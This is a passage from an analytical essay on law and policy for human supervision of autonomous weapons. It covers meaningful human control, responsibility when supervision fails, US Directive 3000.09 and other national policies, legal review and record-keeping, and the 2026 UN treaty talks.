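In Wood's hardest case, an enemy command centre stands in a city, next to an office building. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, work in the command centre alongside the soldiers, and Wood assumes that the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside and might damage the offices next door, or send a small autonomous drone with a gun. The drone recognises uniforms very reliably but weapons less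 so, and will sometimes mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood therefore expects it to kill three to five civilians as well as every soldier. He concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and must do so unless there are overriding military reasons against it.

Wood himself raises the main objection, which is that the bomb kills civilians because they are near the target, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. He answers that the attacker directs both weapons at the command centre. He argues that the drone is not an agent and cannot carry out an "attack" in the legal sense. It only executes a process that a person started, and that person did not aim at a cleaner.

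But if the drone is not an agent, its selections are part of what the attacker does, and she knows it will select cleaners. The Protocol forbids making individual civilians the object of attack, and proportionality permits only *incidental* civilian harm. It is hard to call a death incidental when the weapon fired because the victim fitted its target profile. Wood can avoid this problem only by treating the whole raid as one attack on a building. If each shot counts as a separate attack, the cleaner is the object of the attack that kills her.

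The example also leaves out a third option, using the same drone with a person who sees its video and approves each shot. That person would usually recognise a mop. Wood insists that attackers must reduce civilian harm where feasible, so by his reasoning the attacker would have to use this arrangement if she had a working link and enough operators. She would also need it for the soldiers. Wood says in a note that the law forbids weapons that would guarantee the death of every enemy combatant, so an AWS arguably needs some means of recognising people who are out of the fight, unless its users limit it to single strikes. A drone that goes from room to room and kills every soldier inside would need to recognise those who surrender.

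If thick walls block the radio signal and the only choice is between the bomb and the unsupervised drone, Wood's position is much stronger. It would be strange if a law meant to protect civilians favored the weapon that kills more of them. But this case supports using unsupervised weapons against people only when supervision is not feasible.

### Meaningful human control

Many people who want a human role in attacks ask for "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes, who heads the British campaign group Article 36, coined the phrase in 2013. Heather Roff, who developed the idea with him, recounts its history in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Moyes wanted such control over each individual attack, and his conditions included adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for those who plan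 and carry out the attack. Roff writes that he privately called the phrase a "political concept" meant to bring states to the negotiating table.

The phrase "meaningful human control" is still in use. *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026) opposes letting any weapon choose and attack people unless humans have meaningful control over it. The phrase's meaning is less settled. *Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Moyes, lists "control over what?" and how far engineers could program human control into a weapon as matters for negotiation.

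In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini try to define "meaningful human control". They argue that human control should prevent a malfunction from causing an attack on protected people, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. They adapt a scale of human control over weapons by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
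|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not choose targets | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Approves the attack beforehand |
| 4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises and can abort |
| 5 | Selects and attacks targets within a set mission | Nothing after activation |

A human is in the loop at each of the first three levels, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would make only levels 1 and 2 the normal standard. They would allow level 3 for planned attacks on targets that people have already chosen, and level 4 for purely defensive systems such as Iron Dome. They think loitering, swarming or software that learns should push the requirement back towards levels 1 and 2. They also want displays that people can understand, explanations of the machine's proposals, and training against automation bias. These additions matter because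 an officer who approves a name from Lavender's list in twenty seconds may formally be at level 2 or 3 while exercising little control.

Roff thinks that whether a human is in or on the loop is the wrong test. She defines human control as the processes and rules by which people govern the use of force before, during and after a war, rather than as physical control of a weapon. Nobody has physical control of an arrow after releasing it. She also points out that requiring a human to press the button could favour an unguided bomb over a more accurate autonomous weapon. On her account, an aircraft that chose its own targets and fired at them could be under meaningful human control even if nobody approved or watched the attack.

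Roff's version avoids the criticism by Hepworth and colleagues that the concept assumes people will micromanage machines. But her version is so broad that it is hard to tell what it rules out. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a similar Dutch proposal, under which commanders would exercise control when they plan an attack. They accept that this may work for known targets. With a loitering weapon, however, the state still owes civilians a duty of care during the search, while its commanders may have no way to influence what happens. The same objection applies to Roff's version if the rules require no contact with the weapon after launch.

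Another argument for human control does not depend on machines making mistakes. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that AWS might follow the law better than soldiers. They object that the law permits soldiers to kill lawful targets but does not oblige them to. A soldier with an enemy in his sights may decide to let him go, whereas an AWS would use force to the full extent that the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky find some support for requiring human control in the general principles of IHL and more in human rights law. Their argument is therefore more about how the law could develop than about what commanders are already required to do. A supervisor with a veto could also spare someone, but only if he had time to see whom the weapon was about to kill.

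### Who is responsible when supervision fails

A state may be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Convicting a person of a war crime usually requires proof of what he or she knew or intended. Under Protocol I, for example, an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach only if the attacker acts wilfully and knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm. The US inquiry into Iran Air 655 found no negligence, but the United States agreed in a 1996 settlement to pay the victims' families 61.8 million dollars, without admitting legal liability.

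The person who approved an attack is the easiest to connect to it. If he knew that the target was a farmer's truck, he may be guilty of a war crime. If he honestly mistook the truck for a rocket launcher, he probably is not, although his superiors might discipline him for carelessness. A harder case is an officer who approves a strike after twenty seconds, knowing that about one proposal in ten is wrong. He might be reckless, and international courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough to convict.

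The supervisor may be to blame for failing to act, but only if he had a real opportunity to do so. McFarland's two requirements, information and the ability to affect the weapon, also work well as conditions for blame. A supervisor who sees refugees beside a radar and has six minutes to suspend the attack meets both. If his first warning comes three seconds before the munition can no longer turn away, he meets neither in any useful sense, and the law does not require impossible precautions.

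A commander can be responsible for the decision to activate an autonomous weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher say that an operator commits a war crime if he uses one that cannot tell civilians from combatants in a place where the two mix. So does a commander who orders the attack, or who knows about it and fails to stop it. A commander who learns of it only afterwards must act to hold those responsible accountable. In their view, engineers are not liable unless they specifically designed the weapon to commit war crimes.

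Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that humans will always be accountable, because someone always decides to launch the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini are less sure, because everyone involved might plausibly say that their role was limited or that the weapon behaved unpredictably, and a court might then find that nobody had the state of mind needed for a conviction. Command responsibility may not fill this gap, since it makes commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes, and a weapon cannot commit a crime. If the supervisor is innocent too, prosecutors have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal. They may well succeed if she was reckless, but not if she made a reasonable decision and the software failed in a way that nobody expected.

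Investigators may also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who barely controlled the system that failed. She compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the technology, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The reprimand that an Army board recommended after the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 may be another example, if Hawley is right that it was unfair.

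Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control partly so that someone can be held responsible, which could make this problem worse if a force keeps a supervisor at the console mainly to have someone to blame. *Command Responsibility* (2021) instead proposes commanders' responsibility as the model for meaningful human control. It cites Article 87 of Protocol I, which requires commanders to make sure their subordinates know their legal obligations and to take the necessary steps to prevent violations. On that model, an investigation would start with the person who set up the supervision.

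Good records would help investigators decide. In the earlier fast-missile example, the supervisor needed 37 seconds to stop an engagement and had about 22. A log with those times would show that he could not have prevented a mistake, and investigators could turn to the commander who had relied on his veto. She might say she had not known how long a veto took, but she could no longer say that if she read the log and then used the same arrangement again.

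## What governments require and what treaty talks have produced

No treaty yet sets rules for supervising autonomous weapons, so whether anyone measures how long a veto takes, or keeps a log that would show it, depends mostly on national policy. The United States has published one of the most detailed policies, though it leaves much to the judgment of the officials who apply it.

### The American directive

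Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from 2012. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes the revision as the directive's first major update. The central rule in both versions is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

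The directive does not require a human to be in the loop, or even on it. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that "appropriate" is flexible and that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise judgement over the use of force by deciding where, when and against what to send a weapon. A munition that nobody can contact after launch could therefore satisfy the directive if those decisions were careful enough.

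Such a munition would need senior approval before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Three officials must agree each time, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At the first review, they check that the design would allow appropriate human judgement. At the second, the Department of Defense requires that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow it. The officials also check for a completed legal review, tests that include realistic enemy action, and a way to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings or data.

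The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. In 2023 Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to limit the waivers and make the reviews transparent. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify legislators of waivers and to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These requirements let some legislators check how officials use the directive, but the public may never see the reports.

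#### The exemption for supervised defences

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive exempted some human-supervised weapons from the senior review. The weapons had to be for defending crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers, and they could not select humans as targets. The 2023 version limits the exemption to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. It also covers networked defences, in which the weapon can be some distance from the base or ship it protects.

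The 2023 directive added another exemption, for supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels. Kallenborn, an analyst, told Breaking Defense that the exemption made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

The new exemption is harder to justify than the old one. A ship's gun may have only seconds to save the crew, but an unmanned vehicle has no crew, and the exemption for defending it does not mention urgent or massed attacks. A supervised gun on a robot vehicle could apparently fire at trucks near a village without senior review if its purpose was to protect the vehicle. This presumably includes trucks with people in them, since they still count as equipment. The gun would need ordinary testing and a legal review, but much would depend on its supervisor, and the directive does not limit how many such guns one person may supervise.

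#### Lost contact, displays and training

Under the 2012 directive, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost its data link, it could not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

The 2023 version requires every weapon to complete its engagements within a period, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. If jamming has cut the link, it must end the engagement. The 2023 version has no separate rule for lost links, so a weapon that can still finish within its limits does not have to stop because it has lost contact.

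The change may have little practical effect. A drone that started choosing its own targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode, and the 2023 directive requires senior review of weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes unless an exemption applies. But designers no longer have a plain instruction about what a semi-autonomous drone must not do when it loses contact.

Under the rules on displays, the interface should make clear which actions the operators need to perform and which the system will perform. This could have mattered in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown. If Hawley's account is right, the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready did not realise that the system would then fire by itself. The armed services must also certify that operators have trained to exercise appropriate judgement, and must periodically check that they understand a weapon's limits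 in realistic conditions.

The directive sets no numerical standards for these requirements, such as a minimum warning time for a veto or the share of wrong engagements that a supervisor should stop. The Pentagon could require each programme to set its own figures and test against them, since a single figure would hardly suit both a ship's gun and a loitering munition.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine and the overdue update

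A new chapter on the future of targeting in the Pentagon's unpublished April 2026 doctrine describes a future in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring". According to the Bloomberg report that NDTV republished, the doctrine suggests the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI in targeting but provides none.

The chapter is a forecast, and nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that it authorises any particular weapon. "Human monitoring" could mean a supervisor with a veto and time to use it, or someone who only watches a screen.

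A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Patriot has an automatic mode in which nobody has to approve each engagement, so this cannot mean that a person approves every one. The official may have counted switching on that mode as the critical decision, or may have been speaking only about newer AI software, the subject of the statement's next sentence. Either way, the statement may well be true, but the official did not promise that a person will approve each attack.

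President Trump ordered a new version of directive 3000.09 in a memorandum issued at the start of June. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no updated directive appears to have been published by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) does not mention one, although it describes plans to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters by October 2027.

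The Pentagon could have changed the directive without publishing the new text, as it did with the targeting doctrine. A 2023 law would then require it to inform Congress's defence committees within 30 days. Until a new version is public, the 2023 version remains the best guide to American policy.

### Britain, China and Russia

The British Ministry of Defence's policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may supervise the weapon in real time or control it through limits they set beforehand. The ministry gives the example of defending ships against hypersonic missiles, which may require a weapon that opens fire faster than a person can react. British policy therefore resembles the American directive more than its wording suggests, since neither always requires a person to watch the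 weapon.

China puts more emphasis on the power to stop a weapon. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW expert group, it called autonomous weapons acceptable if they always remain under human control and people can suspend their operation at any time. Taken literally, this would rule out a missile that selects its own target and that nobody can redirect in its final seconds.

But China's proposed ban is much narrower than this standard. It covers only weapons that have all five of these features: they are lethal, they operate without human control for the whole task, nobody can stop them once they start, their effects are indiscriminate, and they can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would therefore seem to exclude a weapon with an off switch that its supervisor never had time to use, and it might also exclude a weapon that nobody could stop if that weapon did not learn.

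Russia told other governments in September 2026 that human control is important for complying with IHL, but that each state should decide the form and methods of that control. The speech appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript made by speech-recognition software.

| State | Human role in its stated policy | Could a weapon that nobody can stop be acceptable? |
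|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force | Yes, normally after senior review |
| United Kingdom | Context-appropriate human involvement | Apparently, if the limits set beforehand are sufficient |
| China | Human control, with the power to suspend at any time | No, but the proposed ban might not cover it |
| Russia | Human control in a form each state chooses | Apparently |

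All four governments can say that humans remain in control, but they would mean quite different things by it. Their published policies also do not show how their forces use particular weapons.

### Legal review of the weapon and its operator

Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the Protocol or other international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its own directives require similar reviews.

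The reviewer has to decide how much the weapon's lawfulness depends on the supervisor. A gun that fires only at objects moving at missile speed over open sea might be lawful with nobody watching, which would make the supervisor an extra precaution. Other weapons might be acceptable only because someone vetoes their mistakes. For these, the reviewer must assess the weapon and its operator together and cannot rely on the manufacturer's figures for the software's accuracy.

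That assessment should include the conditions the operator will face. If one person will supervise eleven munitions at the end of a night shift while also talking to headquarters, testers will learn little about that arrangement by testing a rested operator with one munition. They should also delay and interrupt the data link, and make some of the weapon's mistakes look convincing on the screen.

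Mistakes should also be about as rare in the test as they will be in service, which makes testing slow. Suppose a reviewer wants to be 95 per cent confident that supervisors miss fewer than one in ten wrong engagements. Even if they miss none during the test, it must include at least 29 wrong engagements, because someone who misses one in ten would have just under a 5 per cent chance (0.9^29) of catching all 29. If 2 per cent of engagements are wrong, as in the earlier example, the test needs about 1,450 engagements, which would take about 120 hours at one every five minutes.

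Making the weapon err more often would shorten the test, but it would probably overstate how well the supervisors perform, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Testers could instead reduce the amount of testing by running the long test only for weapons whose lawfulness depends on the supervisor's veto.

The reviewer can also attach conditions to her approval, such as a maximum number of munitions for each supervisor. She has to set them early for them to be useful. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes a SIPRI study of military procurement, the stage at which states specify how people and machines will interact. A lawyer who thinks the job needs two people has much less influence once the government has signed a contract for a one-seat console.

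#### Reviewing software changes

An update can change how well a person supervises even if it improves the weapon. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 engagements were wrong and the supervisor stopped 42 per cent of them, so 11.6 went ahead. Suppose an update halves the number of wrong engagements to 10. If the supervisor still stopped 42 per cent, 5.8 would go ahead. But if he became less watchful because errors were rarer and stopped only 20 per cent, 8 would go ahead. The update would still help, but the old test would overstate the benefit. An update could also do harm, for instance by replacing errors that are obvious on the screen with less obvious ones.

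The American directive requires a legal review when a service modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. It also requires tests after software changes to make sure critical safety features still work. A weapon that has passed senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Someone has to judge whether each change is substantial, perhaps every week in a war where both sides keep changing their drones. The directive also calls for software that engineers can reprogram quickly, which makes frequent changes easier.

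The Pentagon is trying to speed up some reviews. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 asking for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of the reviewers receiving the information they need. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Commanders should also weigh the danger of delay, which is reasonable when drones are attacking their bases. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so details may have changed.

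Ten days could be enough if the file already includes tests with operators, since the ten days begin only when the information arrives, but it is too short to run those tests. The rule against repeated safety reviews carries a similar risk if officials take "the same system" to mean the same hardware and software and overlook a change in the crew's workload.

### Records of what the human saw and did

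Investigators need records from the weapon, the console and the people around it to establish what happened in a particular attack, because tests before fielding can't show that.

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Software version, target profile and mode, with the time of each change | What the weapon was set to attack, and whether it needed approval |
| Original sensor data | What the object was doing, whatever the software or crew made of it |
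| A recording of each operator's display | What the person could see, and when |
| Button presses and files opened | Whether the person looked beyond the machine's conclusion |
| Times at which data and commands left and arrived | Whether a veto could have reached the weapon |
| Radio, telephone and internal voice circuits | What others told the person |
| Intelligence file, with the date of each image | How current the information behind an approval was |
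| Orders, shift times and other duties | Whether the force gave the person a realistic chance to intervene |

The record of the sensor data has to be separate from the record of what the display showed. Captain Rogers's large screens on the *Vincennes* could not show the altitude that the ship's computers recorded, so a record of the sensor data alone would make his mistake look far less understandable. Investigators also need to know which information existed but never reached the approver, because the useful evidence after the strike on the school at Minab included an analyst's notes outside the targeting database.

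The clocks in the weapon and the console have to agree. If video reaches the supervisor three seconds late and the clocks differ by five seconds, investigators could conclude that he ignored a bus he had not yet seen. A munition usually destroys its own log when it explodes, so it has to transmit the data beforehand. Jamming may prevent that, which leaves the console's record as the main evidence.

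A force should also record the attacks that its supervisors vetoed or refused to approve. Without those records, it can count the wrong attacks that supervisors let through, but not the wrong attacks they stopped or the correct ones they stopped by mistake, so it has no good way to tell whether the supervisors are helping.

The American directive requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and it provides for data collection after fielding, but it does not list the records a weapon must keep. Even complete records may not help outsiders, because the armed force that carried out the attack normally holds them.

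### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

Governments have tried to agree on some of these matters in Geneva, under the CCW. The convention's expert group on autonomous weapons met for thirty days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus on 5 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The report contains non-binding elements for a possible instrument, and the group left open whether the instrument itself would be binding.

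The group's definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained this shortly before the group adopted the report, according to the United Nations' machine transcript of the session. As in the American directive, people who pick a particular formation have chosen the targets themselves. A weapon falls within the definition if people choose only a class of objects and it selects which ones to attack. A Patriot battery would presumably count even in semi-automatic mode, because it can also fire by itself.

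#### Human control and judgement

The elements require control and human judgement to ensure that states comply with the law of armed conflict. They do not require a person to approve or watch each attack. The Italian delegate said that people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair raised this possibility in 2025, asking whether people could exercise control before a weapon selects its target. If they can, a commander who sets tight limits and then loses contact with the weapon may still be in control of it.

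Türkiye recorded a similar interpretation before joining the consensus. It does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, or as setting a standard beyond existing law.

The wording changed during the negotiations. A draft from December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In March 2026 the United States reportedly opposed the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgment and care", which other delegations thought too weak. By September, the American and Turkish delegates described the agreed concepts as "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" may no longer apply to "control", which could help a government argue that software can exercise some of it. Human Rights Watch still reads the report as affirming that both human control and human judgement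 are necessary.

#### What the group left out

Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. The final text dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. It also narrowed the applicable law from international law in general to international humanitarian law.

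These cuts matter because a supervisor needs some idea of what a weapon should do next to judge whether it is making a mistake, and investigators need to trace its decisions afterwards. According to the chair, however, the group's measures for reducing risk are still based on a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

Other delegations named further gaps at a preparatory meeting the following week. Panama cited a lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France listed legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, and the technical details of testing. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute. The United States agreed that the group still had to work out when and how states should review modifications,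 and said there had not been enough time.

### The ICRC's proposed duties

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Both bans would apply however well a human supervised the weapon. If South Korea's sentry gun has an automatic mode, for example, the treaty would prohibit using that mode against people, even with an attentive soldier at the console.

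For the remaining weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on targets, on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and on use where civilians are present. It would also require effective human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation. Where necessary, the weapon would have to destroy or neutralise itself. Because supervision is required in addition to the limits, a commander could not use it as a reason to relax them.

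Such a treaty would go well beyond the duty to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that it is unlawful, because a force would also have to make sure that someone could discover the problem and stop the attack. If a veto takes 37 seconds and the weapon gives 22 seconds' warning, intervention is not timely in any ordinary sense. The force would have to detect the threat earlier, restrict the weapon further or require approval before an attack. "Effective" is vaguer than "timely", since the ICRC does not propose what share of mistakes supervisors must catch.

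Treaties can set exact technical limits. The CCW's amended protocol on mines requires that at least nine in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup mechanism, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Negotiators could set similar figures for an autonomous weapon's self-neutralisation. A figure for human supervision would be much harder to agree on, because it depends on the crew, the workload and how often the weapon errs.

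One difficulty with a general duty of supervision is that it would cover some weapons that are hard to communicate with but not very dangerous to civilians, such as a torpedo aimed at a warship in an otherwise empty sea. The ICRC's other limits would already protect civilians there. Negotiators might reasonably exempt such cases, but governments could interpret any exemption too broadly.

### The October vote and the November mandate

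The American and Russian objections concern both the need for new law and timing. Russia sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions or bans, and says autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States has stressed that much remains to be worked out about how existing law applies. At the September meeting it asked for several more years of talks, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

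The American argument is partly persuasive, because a treaty that required "effective supervision" without settling how to test it might change little. But the experts had already discussed the subject for more than a decade, and Austria argued that another mandate only to discuss would not resolve the remaining issues. Voluntary exchanges would be more useful if governments shared their test results as well as their policies.

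In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. The ICRC counts 163 states that support the call, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. The resolution followed similar texts, including the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which affirms that both IHL and human rights law apply to these weapons. Such resolutions do not bind states, but the vote shows how isolated the opponents of negotiation are.

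Isolation matters much less under the CCW, which works by consensus. Before its Review Conference in November, Human Rights Watch (2026) explained that campaign groups wanted the conference to approve one year of negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference. According to A News, major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

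The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and will recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

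Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate through the General Assembly, where a few states can't block a majority. South Africa, India and South Korea have warned against splitting the work between forums. Governments negotiated the treaty banning anti-personnel mines outside the CCW in 1997, within about a year, and most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. A treaty on autonomous weapons reached the same way could set a clear duty of supervision for its members, but some of the armed forces most likely to use such weapons at scale could remain outside it.
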